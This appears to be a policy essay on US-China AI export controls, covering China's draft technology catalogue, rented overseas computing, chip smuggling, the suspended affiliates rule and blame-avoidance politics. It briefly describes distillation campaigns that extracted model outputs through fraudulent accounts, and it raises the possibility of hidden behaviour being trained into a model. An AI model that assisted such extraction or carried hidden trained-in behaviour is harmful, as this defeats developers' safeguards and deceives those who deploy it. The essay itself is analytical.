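Hearings take up executives' time and reduce their control. After hours of questioning in early December, Nvidia's chief executive and general counsel can expect more in 2027, Meeks said in EconoTimes' *Meeks Says Nvidia’s Advanced-Chip Sales to China Face More Scrutiny in 2027* (2026). The company's board has also taken direct charge of export compliance. Nvidia had sales to gain in China, where its chief executive once put the AI market at $50 billion. A laboratory giving its weights away would lack that reason to put up with the scrutiny.

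Meta's experience suggests that an accusation alone may do a company little harm. In April 2025 Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director at Facebook, told a Senate subcommittee led by Josh Hawley that, starting in 2015, the company had briefed Chinese officials on AI and other technologies to win access to China's market. She linked those briefings to reports that Chinese military researchers had built on Llama, Meta's family of open-weight models. Meta called the testimony "divorced from reality and riddled with false claims" and said it does not operate its services in China.

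The link to Llama is the weakest part of the testimony. Wynn-Williams left Meta in 2017, about six years before it released the first Llama model, and researchers anywhere could get the weights without a briefing. Whether or not the rest is true, the government did not visibly punish Meta. A month after the testimony, Meta announced a partnership with the defense contractor Anduril to build headsets for American soldiers, and in September the federal procurement agency cleared Llama for use across the government. Meta may have lost goodwill or contracts without the public learning of it, but nobody has shown that it did.

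Staff reactions are harder to predict. In 2018 more than 1,400 Google employees signed a letter protesting the secrecy around Dragonfly, a censored search engine the company was developing for China, and a few resigned. Google later told the Senate that it had ended the project. The protesters were mainly worried about censorship and surveillance, so they might have felt differently about an agreement meant to prevent a war. Staff may also leave because a company takes a tough position on China. Yao Shunyu, a researcher who left Anthropic for Google DeepMind in 2025, said publicly that Anthropic's statements about China were one of his reasons.

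Anthropic has tied its reputation to keeping China behind. In September 2025 it stopped serving companies with majority Chinese ownership anywhere in the world, and an executive told the Financial Times that this would cost it revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. When industry groups lobbied against the chip bills in 2026, Roll Call called Anthropic the notable exception among the major AI companies. The position also suits its business, since tighter controls hold back its Chinese competitors, but it did not protect the company from the Pentagon or the Commerce Department.

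Anthropic supports talks with Chinese experts on AI safety, though it thinks they are most productive when the United States has a large lead. If voters' reasoning about hawks also applies to companies, which Mattes and Weeks did not test, Anthropic would be a more believable advocate of sharing than a company eager for Chinese customers. It would first have to explain why it no longer held the position in its own policy paper.

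## China's own barriers to exchanging AI

Even if an American president overcame resistance from Congress and the licensing officers, an exchange would still need China's agreement. A mutual exchange would also require Chinese technology to leave China, and Chinese officials spent much of 2026 preparing to control such exports. On 16 October they proposed requiring export licenses for models trained with 10²⁶ operations or more. BIS had chosen the same threshold for its January 2025 control on model weights, which it deleted five weeks after the Chinese proposal.

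### The Export Control Law and the catalogue

China's Export Control Law, which took effect in December 2020, covers military, nuclear and dual-use items, including technology. It applies both to items that leave the country and to items that a Chinese citizen or organization provides to a foreigner. A Chinese engineer in California could therefore need permission from Beijing to explain a controlled process to an American colleague. The colleague might also need permission from BIS to share technology in reply.

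The Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) showed how far the law can reach in an October 2025 order on rare earths, the metals used in strong magnets. MOFCOM's *公布对稀土相关技术实施出口管制的决定* (2025) required licenses to export know-how, including details such as process parameters and simulation data. Exporters also needed a license for technology not on the control list if they knew it would substantially help rare earth production abroad. China suspended the order a month later under its trade truce with Washington, but officials could write a similar one for AI training methods.

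So far, Chinese authorities have dealt with AI mainly through an older catalogue of technologies based on China's Foreign Trade Law. CSET's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export [July 2025]* (2025), a translation by a Georgetown University research center, lists technologies that may not be exported and a much larger number that are restricted. To export a restricted technology, a company first needs a letter of intent from the provincial commerce authorities, according to Covington's *China Revises Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2023). It can't sign a binding contract until it has the letter. Only an entity registered in China can apply, so an American laboratory would depend on its Chinese partner or a local subsidiary to do so.

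AI first appeared in China's export control catalogue in August 2020, three weeks after President Trump ordered a ban on transactions with ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. Clifford Chance's *The Legal Landscape for Artificial Intelligence in Mainland China* lists the new restricted entries, which included interactive AI interfaces and personalized recommendations based on data analysis. These entries were not aimed at frontier models, and neither was a 2022 Ministry of Commerce proposal to narrow the interface entry to Chinese and minority languages, which Akin Gump's *The Ministry of Commerce published a draft amendment* (2022) describes.

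### The October 2026 draft

MOFCOM's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), a joint notice with the science ministry, proposed adding 40 technologies to the catalogue, 23 of them in AI. Exporting a large model would require a license if it took at least 10²⁶ operations to train, has at least 2 trillion parameters, or ranks in the world's top ten on mainstream public evaluations at the time of export. Token Runner's *Beijing's Turn* (2026), an item-by-item review of the annex, reports that the draft would also restrict AI chip designs at 14 nanometers or below and the technology behind clusters of more than 10,000 accelerators.

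The ranking test would cover different models as the field advanced. A model ranked ninth in January might fall to fifteenth by June and no longer meet the test, but a model with 2 trillion parameters would stay restricted until the ministries raised the parameter threshold.

The ministries would ban some exports outright, including techniques for making AI write malicious code. The ban would also cover AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) designed for defense or critical infrastructure, according to *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks* (Chan, 2026). Models trained on China's "core data" and offered as a service would be banned from export too. Chinese law defines core data broadly, as data that bears on national security, the lifelines of the economy or major public interests.

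A MOFCOM spokesperson described generous exceptions to the controls, as Xie and Huang (2026) reported for the state news agency Xinhua in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*. Foreign customers could keep using restricted models through apps and programming interfaces. The controls would not cover technology already in the public domain, so anyone could still copy Kimi K3, even though it is well over the parameter limit. New open-weight releases and joint research using overseas resources would qualify for automatic licenses, which the spokesperson said would be issued almost as soon as a company filed.

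The American rule had exempted open weights entirely, so the Chinese draft is a little stricter about publication. It may be more lenient about private transfers, since BIS would have applied a presumption of denial to license applications for exports to a laboratory in Beijing, whereas the spokesperson said the Chinese list was not aimed at any country. That claim is untested, because no one has yet applied to send a frontier model to an American company.

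The comment period closed on 15 November, and the ministries do not appear to have published a final version. But since 16 October companies have had to register before they transfer ownership of a listed technology abroad, license it for foreign use, or let its owner come under foreign control. Registration gives officials advance notice of who is sending what to whom, but it is not a license. Token Runner notes that MiniMax, a Chinese developer, told the Hong Kong stock exchange a week after the requirement began that it had registered the open-source release and overseas licensing of some of its models.

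### Keeping Chinese models in and American models out

Reports from the summer had suggested tougher measures. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026), a Reuters story from July, describes a month of meetings between MOFCOM and companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. Two people familiar with the talks said the participants discussed limits on the most advanced models, including open versions. One said officials had raised the idea of making it an offense under China's national security law to leak or steal proprietary AI. According to a Financial Times report summarized in OODA Loop's *China weighs tighter export controls on AI models and chips*, officials discussed limiting foreign downloads of weights while leaving services open.

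Under the October draft, a company that wants to publish a model can expect an automatic license. This is less restrictive than some observers expected. They had concluded that China was about to close its best models, and MacCarthy wrote in July that it was moving toward requiring this. Either the ministries dropped the idea or they are keeping it for later. Once companies have to file before each release, officials could withdraw the automatic license for one category of model without building a new system.

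There is less evidence about China's barriers to American models, and most of it comes from outside the Chinese government. China has not approved any American model for use, and the main American developers officially bar Chinese users, but MacCarthy reports that researchers and company experts in China use these models through foreign proxies. The authorities implicitly tolerated this until they told users to uninstall Anthropic's models, saying that security flaws allowed American surveillance. Alibaba banned its employees from using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, starting 10 July, according to The News International's *China may restrict access to its most advanced AI models* (2026).

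Beijing has also turned down hardware that Washington was willing to sell. According to the newsletter AI Central, Chinese customs agents were told in January 2026 to block Nvidia's H200. The American terms required the chips to stay inside China, while Chinese officials wanted companies to limit their Nvidia purchases to operations abroad. This is probably part of the reason fewer chips arrived than BIS approved.

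China might refuse an American model even if it was good. Running the weights on Chinese servers would address the worry about surveillance through Anthropic's service, but the developer could still have trained hidden behavior into the model, and Chinese engineers would have a hard time proving that it hadn't.

### Offers of cooperation, and two readings of them

China has repeatedly offered to cooperate on AI. At a conference in Shanghai in July 2025, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization and a plan for global AI governance. In October 2026 the MOFCOM spokesperson promised the organization's members extra help with the technology exports they need for training, technology sharing and common rules. An American laboratory could not count on that help unless the United States were a member. Bilateral talks have been more modest. Chan reports progress on an AI safety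 dialogue and on a mechanism for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security, neither of which requires anyone to hand over a model.

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, see the organization as a way for Beijing to write the rules and speed the flow of technology to itself and its allies. China is behind in models and chips, they argue, so it gains from any scheme that spreads technology or slows the leader. Their precedent is Atoms for Peace, the 1953 American program that shared civilian nuclear technology, some of which ended up in weapons programs. They also point out that a Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude Code for espionage in the same year that Li made his proposal. (They disclose that Anthropic's Claude largely wrote the section containing these passages.)

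Dodge and Hochberg's account of China's incentives is plausible, but they have no direct evidence of what Li's government intended. Chinese laboratories have also given away a great deal by publishing their models' weights, which fits poorly with a plan only to acquire technology. They answer that China trains its open models on American ones and releases them to hurt American companies' business. That could be true of some releases, but a smaller company trying to win users has a commercial reason to do the same.

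Many Chinese scholars see the American controls much as Dodge and Hochberg see the Chinese offers. Xiao Qian, who works on AI governance at Tsinghua University in Beijing, argues in *US-China AI race must strike a balance between security and openness* that Washington wants to stay ahead and that "slowing competitors is becoming an equally important objective". She worries most about developing countries, which may have to accept the terms of a few American firms. She accepts that security matters and asks how to "prevent security narratives from becoming tools of exclusion".

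Another Chinese view, Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026), describes a two-track US policy of tightening access to advanced chips while packaging American chips, models and security standards for sale around the world.

Xiao wrote six months before the October draft, but much of her criticism now applies to it. Chinese analysts quoted in Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) defend the draft with a reason that an American official could also have given for ECCN 4E091. They say that China used to rely on imported technology and now exports its own as well, so it has more to protect.

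### What a joint laboratory would need from Beijing

Suppose the October draft becomes final and a leading Chinese company joins a joint laboratory headquartered in California, of the kind Goldstein and Salib propose.

| What leaves China | Permission needed in Beijing |
|---|---|
| Weights already published, such as Kimi K3's | None |
| Answers from a restricted model that stays on servers in China | None |
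| Weights of the Chinese partner's unreleased frontier model | A license, perhaps automatic if this counts as joint research |
| Methods for running a cluster of more than 10,000 accelerators | A license, perhaps automatic for the same reason |
| A model trained on core data and offered as a service | Not available, because the export is prohibited |
| Ownership of the partner's restricted technology | A license, and registration already |

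The joint research exception looks like the best route, but it seems to be written for Chinese companies that use foreign computers or work with foreign researchers. It may not cover giving a finished model to an American partner.

The joint model would surely exceed 10²⁶ operations, so it matters where the laboratory trains it. The other country's copy would have to leave under the host country's law, which is American if the data center is in California and Chinese if it is in Guizhou. The host government could keep its own copy and withhold the other. Training in a third country would weaken that control, but each partner would still have to export its methods and data there.

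Goldstein and Salib also want each country to have its own version of the model. If the Chinese government trained its version further on core data and offered it as a service, the draft would forbid sending a copy abroad, even for inspection. American experts would have to examine it in China or trust that the extra training had not made it better than the American version. The joint laboratory was supposed to remove the suspicion that one country had a better model.

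American laboratories' military ties could be another barrier. MOFCOM's *关于调整发布《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》的公告* (2025) places dual-use technologies in the catalogue under the export control regime. Since December 2024 China has barred exports of dual-use items to American military users, and *中国出口管制的常态化演进* (Jiang, Xiong and Shi, 2026), a review by the Chinese law firm Han Kun, describes a similar ban for Japan in January 2026. Several American laboratories have held Pentagon contracts, so a Chinese official could reasonably ask whether a model sent to one of them was going to a military user.

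A merger would be even harder. In April 2026 China's state planning agency ordered Meta to unwind its $2 billion purchase of Manus, an AI start-up whose Chinese founders had moved it abroad. The Straits Times reports that the authorities have also investigated whether Manus and similar companies broke export control laws. It has separately reported wider travel curbs on top AI staff at private firms, some of whom would need to travel to California for a joint laboratory there.

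China's leaders could remove most of these barriers faster than an American president could remove those in the United States. The ministries can change the technology export catalogue by notice, and have revised it several times since 2001, and no opposition party can subpoena the minister. The ministries could also restore the restrictions just as quickly, which is a drawback for the American partner.

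### Why neither government wants to relax first

Each government fears how the other might use frontier AI. Lutnick based his June letter on the risk that Chinese military intelligence would use Anthropic's models. Two of Reuters' sources said Chinese officials worry that Washington will use Mythos against China. *Beijing considers limiting access to advanced models* (2026), an analysis by the research firm Trivium China, suggests that Beijing saw the American government controlling the release of such models and wanted a similar power.

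The June order also strengthened the Chinese case for self-sufficiency. An analyst told Fortune (2026) that it was "a great move for China", which has its own chips and software. A Shanghai company that had built its product on Fable 5 through a proxy would have lost access overnight. Each American restriction makes it harder to argue in Beijing for depending on an American partner, and Chinese restrictions have the same effect in Washington.

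Article 48 of the Export Control Law lets China respond in kind when another country abuses export controls against it. The Star's *China team drafts 'comprehensive' sanctions list targeting US, allies* (2026) reports that Chinese researchers used patent data and expert reviews to pick 63 technologies that China could restrict. Nobody has shown that the ministries drew on this work in October. Still, a control that can be used to retaliate can also be used in negotiations, and neither government has much reason to lift one without a concession in return.

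Some Chinese controls would remain even if the United States dropped all its own. MOFCOM wants to ban exports of malicious-code techniques because attackers could use them against critical infrastructure, defense and government systems, and because non-state actors or "malicious entities" might obtain them. BIS was similarly worried about terrorists when it wrote the control on model weights.

Tighter Chinese controls could make an exchange easier to defend in Washington. At present, the United States would be trading closed weights for Chinese models, most of which it can already download for free. If China kept its next generation of models closed, a president could tell Congress what the United States was getting in return, but the exchange would then depend on officials in both countries.

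## Leakage that Washington knew about and left open

While the two governments wrote rules against exchanging AI, Chinese developers were already getting a lot of American AI technology. They rented American chips in other countries, bought smuggled ones and trained models on the outputs of American models. They could also use the gaps Washington left when it wrote rules and then didn't apply them.

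American officials knew about all four channels by the end of 2025. But an agency that knows about a leak may lack the staff or legal power to stop it, or companies may persuade it to wait. The case for deliberate tolerance is strongest for a rule on affiliates of blacklisted companies, because officials suspended it during a trade truce, and weakest for smuggling, because prosecutors pursued it. No evidence in any of the four cases shows that officials wanted China to have the technology.

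### Rented computing in overseas data centers

A Chinese company that could not legally buy an advanced Nvidia chip could still rent one in Malaysia. The chip stayed in the data center while the company sent its code and data over the network and got a trained model back. This was generally lawful under BIS's advisory opinions on cloud computing, even though it partly defeated the purpose of the chip controls.

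BIS knew about the problem by October 2023, when it extended its chip controls to the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies and asked the public how it should deal with cloud access. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify their foreign customers and report the training of powerful models, but it did not finish the rule before Biden left office. The Diffusion Rule's limits on chips might have slowed the rentals, but Commerce dropped them in May 2025.

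By then the business was growing fast. The House Select Committee on China's April 2026 report, *Buy What It Can, Steal What It Must*, cites news accounts that Alibaba was training its latest models in Southeast Asia. ByteDance was reportedly using about 36,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips in Malaysia through a company called Aolani Cloud. That project cost more than $2.5 billion, roughly 25 times the value of the hardware Aolani had owned before. Another supplier, Megaspeed, was at the center of the Nvidia scandal. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) cites reports that its deals with Nvidia totaled $12 billion, and some of those chips may have gone on to China itself.

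No reliable total exists for the rented computing, but the reaction when Washington finally restricted it suggests its importance. The research firm SemiAnalysis counts $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or canceled since the November 2026 rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a news summary. Moonshot, the developer of Kimi K3, usually leaves six months between major releases. It expects to need 12 months or more if it loses all its overseas computing, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

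It was also unclear whether Chinese-owned companies abroad could buy the chips without a license. On 31 May 2026 BIS confirmed that they needed one wherever they were located. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reports that they may have been able to buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips without a license for as long as 18 months, and that Trump administration officials disputed whether the gap had existed. The disagreement probably goes back to the Diffusion Rule, which had rewritten the older license requirements. Morrison Foerster notes that once Commerce stopped enforcing that rule, companies could not be sure which parts still applied.

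### The new section 744.24

In August 2026, Tom's Hardware's *New US export controls reportedly target Chinese access to remote AI servers* described a planned rule on rented computing that industry might see in September. The rule took effect on 19 November, a little over three years after BIS first asked for comments on the problem.

Section 744.24 of the EAR regulates the rental indirectly. It requires a license to send advanced chips to a data center if the sender knows that the data center will provide a large amount of computing power to companies based in China, another D:5 country or Macau, or to companies whose ultimate parent is based in one of those places. "Large" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP).

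To find a chip's TPP, multiply the trillions of operations it can perform each second by the number of bits in the numbers it works on. An Nvidia H100 performs about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers:

990 × 16 = 15,840 TPP

12,000,000 ÷ 15,840 ≈ 760 chips

The newer B200 performs about 4,500 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of 36,000. Only about 333 of them are needed to reach the limit. ByteDance's reported 36,000 chips in Malaysia have a combined TPP of about 1.3 billion, or 108 times the limit.

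The threshold is low for training a frontier model. 760 H100s, each sustaining 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, would need more than ten years to perform 10²⁶ operations. A Chinese company could in principle rent just under the limit from each of many operators, but BIS counts data centers together if they share work over a network, according to Morrison Foerster. Training one large model across separate sites would usually require such a network.

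The rule also covers later changes of use. Otherwise a data center could buy chips to serve a Brazilian bank and replace the bank with a Chinese laboratory a month later.

BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or videos people see, because it considers them less dangerous. The chips that rank videos can also train a language model, so the exemption depends on data center operators knowing what their customers are doing.

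Data centers inside the United States appear to be another gap. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) point out in *No Red Flags*, a SemiAnalysis newsletter published after the rule, that Chinese companies can legally build data centers there and use them from abroad. Section 744.24 applies when someone exports a chip or transfers it in a foreign country, so it doesn't apply when Nvidia sells a chip to a data center in Texas.

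### Why the rental gap lasted three years

BIS's own advisory opinions made it awkward to treat a rental as an export. In November 2026 the agency avoided this problem by using existing law to control the chips going into the data center instead of the service coming out. The House Select Committee on China had recommended much the same in April. The committee also wanted Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act, but said only that the bill would "simplify" cloud restrictions. A lack of legal power is therefore a weak explanation for the delay, unless a court later finds that the new rule exceeds the agency's authority. A shortage of staff makes a rule hard to enforce, but it doesn't explain much of the delay either, since several agencies were asking for this rule.

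Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that Treasury and others had pushed for months for action on Megaspeed and chip exports, and that Commerce had obstructed it, according to TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware*. Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, concluded that Commerce had "resisted publishing this rule to the bitter end". Bessent was a party to the dispute, and McGuire inferred his conclusion from a press release. But according to that release, Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, which suggests that Commerce was not eager to write it.

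Commercial pressure probably contributed. TechSpot reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had lobbied Trump to keep export controls loose, arguing that American companies competing abroad would help hold back Chinese rivals. Industry had also protested against the Diffusion Rule. But the published accounts don't connect a particular request from Nvidia to a particular delay at Commerce, and an official could have believed Huang's argument without any pressure.

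On this evidence, officials tolerated the rental gap, in that they knew about it and could have narrowed it sooner but did not. Their critics accuse them of being slow and too friendly to industry, which is different from wanting Chinese laboratories to catch up.

### Smuggled chips

Smugglers usually name a false buyer, often in a third country, and the chips travel on to China. Prosecutors have brought a series of cases, which the House Select Committee on China lists:

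| Date | Alleged scheme | Value |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Two Chinese nationals charged in Los Angeles over shipments through Singapore and Malaysia | Tens of millions of dollars |
| December 2025 | One guilty plea and two arrests over Nvidia H100 and H200 chips | At least $160 million |
| March 2026 | A co-founder of the server maker Super Micro and two associates indicted over Nvidia-powered servers | $2.5 billion |
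| March 2026 | Three people charged over an attempt to order 750 servers through Thai companies | $170 million |

Except for the guilty plea, these are accusations, and they cover only the schemes that investigators found. Nanos and colleagues estimate that restricted Nvidia chips needing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have ended up in China. If each chip and its share of the servers and cooling use 1.5 to 2 kilowatts, that is between 750,000 and a million chips. If the estimate is right, even the largest prosecution, at $2.5 billion, concerned a small part of the trade, since that sum buys about 50,000 chips at $400,000 for a server with eight of them.

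Most of the data behind that estimate is private, and SemiAnalysis sells it to subscribers. The public part comes from trade statistics. The value of the servers China reports importing from Taiwan is 75 times the value Taiwan reports sending to China. Nanos and colleagues acknowledge that much of the difference has an innocent cause. Taiwan records where it ships a server, while China records where the server was made, so a Taiwanese server that passes through Malaysia appears only in China's figures. Many of these servers are also ordinary machines that need no license.

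The prices are better evidence. Servers that reached China from Malaysia and Indonesia were worth $350,000 to $450,000 on average, which is far too much for ordinary servers and about right for AI servers. Nanos and colleagues put this trade at $11 billion or more in 2026. At $400,000 a server, that would be about 220,000 chips. This is well short of their full estimate, but they believe re-exports from the United States are an even larger source. Readers can check the trade figures but not the 1.5 gigawatts, so it is safer to call smuggling a multibillion-dollar business than to rely on a particular number of chips.

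Officials have known about individual cases in some detail. In December 2025 The Information reported that the Chinese developer DeepSeek was building its next model on several thousand banned Blackwell chips. Two months later a senior Trump administration official told Reuters that the chips were probably in a data center in Inner Mongolia. In April the House committee, which recounts both reports, was still asking BIS to consider putting DeepSeek on the Entity List.

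A lack of money and legal tools explains smuggling better than deliberate tolerance does. A government that wanted to ignore smuggling would not have indicted the co-founder of a major server maker. But BIS has fewer than 600 funded positions for all its work, and the committee says that export enforcement lacks resources, that criminal violations are very hard to prove and that the law tightly caps civil penalties. American officials also can't enter a building in Inner Mongolia to remove the chips.

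But the government also gave up a useful tool in May 2025 when it dropped the Diffusion Rule, which would have required licenses for large shipments of advanced chips to Malaysia. The November 2026 rule restored a license requirement for Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) now says all have a higher than normal risk of diversion. In the 18 months between, an exporter could generally ship chips to a Malaysian company without BIS reviewing the sale first.

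Companies that sold the chips had little commercial reason to ask where they went next, since a sale to an intermediary earns as much as a sale to an end user. They reacted quickly once the rule changed. According to reports that Nanos and colleagues collected, Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to halt AI server shipments to four Southeast Asian countries, and Dell and Super Micro told customers there that they could not deliver existing orders. This suggests that a license requirement in 2025 would have reduced leakage, though it would also have stopped many legitimate sales.

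### Distillation of American models

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google don't offer their models in China, so Chinese developers have distilled them through resellers and accounts opened under false pretenses.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives the most detailed figures. It attributes three distillation campaigns to Chinese laboratories. The campaigns used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges, each a question and its answer. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million exchanges, Moonshot for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for over 150,000. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

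Other companies have published less. OpenAI said in February 2026 that most of the hostile distillation it had observed seemed to come from China, with some from Russia. Google described one campaign of more than 100,000 prompts against its Gemini models, but did not attribute the general rise in such attacks to China alone.

It is hard to tell how much this helped. If Claude's answers averaged 1,000 words, 16 million of them would total 16 billion words, while developers train large models on trillions. Distillation on that scale can't replace the main training run, but it could be very useful afterwards, when developers teach a model to write code or work through a problem. Anthropic says these laboratories' rapid progress depends "in significant part" on what they extracted. The exchange counts don't establish that, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in the claim, though it also has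 better data than anyone outside the company. Evidence of distillation also comes from Reuters, which reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job notices and other documents and found increasingly sophisticated uses of American models' output, as reported in AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026).

Congress knew about the leakage by April 2025, when the House committee published a report on DeepSeek that drew on information from OpenAI. A year later the committee asked for much more, including a review of DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax for the Entity List and a legal definition of hostile distillation as a controlled technology transfer. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that by mid-October 2026 the government had not put any Chinese open-weight developer on the list over distillation, and the executive branch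 had issued no comprehensive policy on it. Most of the visible defense came from the companies. Anthropic, for example, restricted users' ability to edit earlier parts of a conversation, which makes it harder to extract the model's reasoning. In late November The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* described both the government and American developers as clamping down, but the government measure it led with was the chip rule.

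Legal uncertainty explains Washington's inaction on distillation better than its inaction on rented computing. Distillation is an ordinary technique that laboratories use on their own models, and breaking a website's terms of service is not automatically a crime. The House Select Committee on China acknowledges that existing law "does not always reach cleanly" some of the conduct it describes. BIS claimed power over access to models in its June order against Anthropic, but a license requirement would do little to stop people who already lie about who they are.

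BIS could have added the companies to the Entity List, as it did with Zhipu in January 2025. A listing would have made it harder for them to buy American goods and would have embarrassed them abroad, though it would not have closed the fraudulent accounts. Officials may have held back to protect the trade truce with Beijing. This is a guess, but a reasonable one, since the administration had also refused to blacklist dozens of other Chinese companies.

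The warnings came from Anthropic and OpenAI, so lobbying by the frontier laboratories doesn't explain the inaction. Other American companies might have objected to a broad ban, since many of them build on distilled models, including Chinese ones they can download for free.

### The suspended rule on affiliates

The Affiliates Rule, which extended Entity List restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed parties, applied for about six weeks. After trade talks with China, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) suspended it for a year from 10 November 2025 (Caixin, *美国暂停50%股权穿透监管规则一年 一家中国实体移出“实体清单”*, 2025). A later BIS notice extended the suspension to 10 January 2027. Exporters could rely on these formal changes, unlike the May 2025 press release on the Diffusion Rule.

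No public figures seem to exist for what listed companies have bought through subsidiaries since then. They may have bought very few advanced AI chips this way, because a separate rule already requires a license if the buyer's ultimate parent is Chinese. The suspension matters more for ordinary software, older equipment and other items that need a license only because of who is buying them. Closed model weights are now probably in that group.

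Cadence, an American maker of chip design software, agreed to plead guilty and pay more than $140 million for supplying China's National University of Defense Technology, a listed organization, through front entities. This was illegal even without the Affiliates Rule, which would not necessarily have covered those entities because a front need not be a majority-owned subsidiary.

Officials clearly chose to leave this gap open. They had the legal power to close it, because they had already put the rule into force, and they did not need more money, because the rule leaves exporters to investigate who owns their customers. The timing suggests that officials acted for diplomatic reasons, though exporters had good reason to dislike that work and some probably said so. On 9 November 2026, the day the American extension took effect, China's Ministry of Commerce announced that it would suspend its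 own export controls on 16 American organizations for another two months. Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026) quotes the ministry as saying that this carried out an agreement from the latest trade talks. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) describes the American extension as part of the same truce.

The background section of the BIS notice lists the dates but gives no reason. The simplest reading is that Washington accepted some leakage in return for Chinese concessions, including the suspension of Beijing's rare earth controls a year earlier. Chinese companies benefited, but helping them was not the purpose of the deal.

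The House committee wants Congress to put the rule into statute through the STOP Shells Act, which would make it harder for a president to trade it away.

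## Why leaving a leak can be easier than approving a transfer

A Commerce Department official can let a Chinese laboratory use American AI technology by signing an export license, or by reading a report about chips rented in Malaysia and never proposing a rule. The laboratory may gain about as much either way, but only the license creates a signed approval that a hostile senator can cite at a hearing.

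The argument that politics favors the second official has to draw on research into different subjects, including economic summits, covert wars and squatting in Latin America. Some of this research applies to AI better than the rest.

### Blame for acting and for not acting

Weaver (1986), in *The Politics of Blame Avoidance*, argued that politicians care more about avoiding blame for unpopular actions than about winning credit for popular ones. He traced this to a negativity bias among voters, who react more strongly to losses than to gains.

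Sharing a frontier model is close to a worst case politically, because the public would notice if Chinese hackers used the model against an American hospital, but would not notice a war that the transfer prevented.

Weaver described several ways politicians avoid blame, including keeping an issue off the agenda, passing the decision to someone else, finding a scapegoat, and joining the popular side once it is clear which side that is. A license application makes this difficult because BIS has to answer it, whereas nobody has to answer a report about smuggling. If the smuggling becomes a scandal, politicians can blame the smuggler.

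Fear of blame can also lead politicians to give up discretion, even when they could earn credit by using it. But the White House opposed the chip bills in Congress even though they would relieve it of some awkward decisions, so avoiding blame can't have been its only concern.

### Deals that nobody has to ratify

Robert Putnam's 1988 article *Diplomacy and Domestic Politics* describes a negotiator who bargains at two tables, one with the foreign government and one with the people at home who must accept the result. Putnam called the deals those people would accept the "win-set". Two governments can reach a lasting agreement only where their win-sets overlap.

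Putnam's main case was the 1978 economic summit in Bonn, where West Germany agreed to stimulate its economy and the United States agreed to let domestic oil prices rise. He showed that the deal worked because an influential group inside each government already wanted the policy for its own reasons. A similar group that wants to share AI models is hard to find. Chip companies want to sell to China, but they have no obvious reason to campaign for free model weights.

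A leak avoids this problem because nobody at home has to ratify it. But it also gives up a bargaining advantage that Putnam identified. A negotiator with a skeptical legislature can ask for more by pointing out that the legislature would reject anything less. That argument gives little leverage if the other country already has the technology.

Secrecy can suit both governments. Washington can keep calling its controls strict, and Beijing can urge companies to rely on Chinese chips while some of those companies train on Nvidia's in Southeast Asia. Austin Carson and Keren Yarhi-Milo argued in *Covert Communication* (2017) that governments can also use covert action to send each other believable messages. A rival's intelligence services often notice a secret arms program that the public may miss. Their evidence came from Cold War interventions, where a program's cost and the risk of escalation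 helped make the message believable.

A government gives up little by tolerating a leak, so doing so is a weak signal of goodwill. A Chinese official who sees chips arriving through Malaysia can't easily tell whether the US government is being generous, is short of inspectors or has given in to Nvidia. Carson and Yarhi-Milo were also mainly explaining how governments show resolve, so applying their theory to goodwill is a stretch. Their work helps explain why a government might expect a rival to notice what it does quietly, but it doesn't show that Beijing has read any American leak as a friendly gesture.

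### When non-enforcement is a choice

Holland (2015), in *Voting for Forbearance*, distinguishes choosing to tolerate violations of the law from being too weak to stop them. She defines forbearance as "intentional and revocable government leniency toward violations of the law". The government must be able to enforce the law, choose not to, and be able to reverse that choice.

Holland studied laws that poor people in Latin American cities often break, such as those against squatting and street vending. In her survey experiment in Bogotá, 60 percent of poor voters thought a candidate who promised not to enforce such laws served their interests, compared with 25 percent for a candidate who planned to enforce them. She also examined more than 300 local campaign platforms in Lima and found promises of leniency throughout the poor districts.

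Politicians in those cities could therefore be openly lenient and win votes for it. Export controls are different because the Chinese laboratories that benefit from lenient enforcement can't vote in the United States. American exporters also benefit and can lobby, but a candidate would struggle to build a popular campaign around letting them ignore the rules.

Commerce's refusal to enforce the Diffusion Rule fits Holland's definition fairly well, since the department chose it and could have reversed it. Such leniency can be easy to revoke. In May 2026, for example, BIS let "bona fide" data center operators keep using advanced chips "until further notice", but did not define "bona fide" or say how long the permission would last, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026).

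Most rented computing falls outside the definition because it was lawful, so there was no violation to tolerate. Stolen weights don't meet the requirement of being revocable because, although a government can start prosecuting thieves after years of ignoring them, it can't get the weights back.

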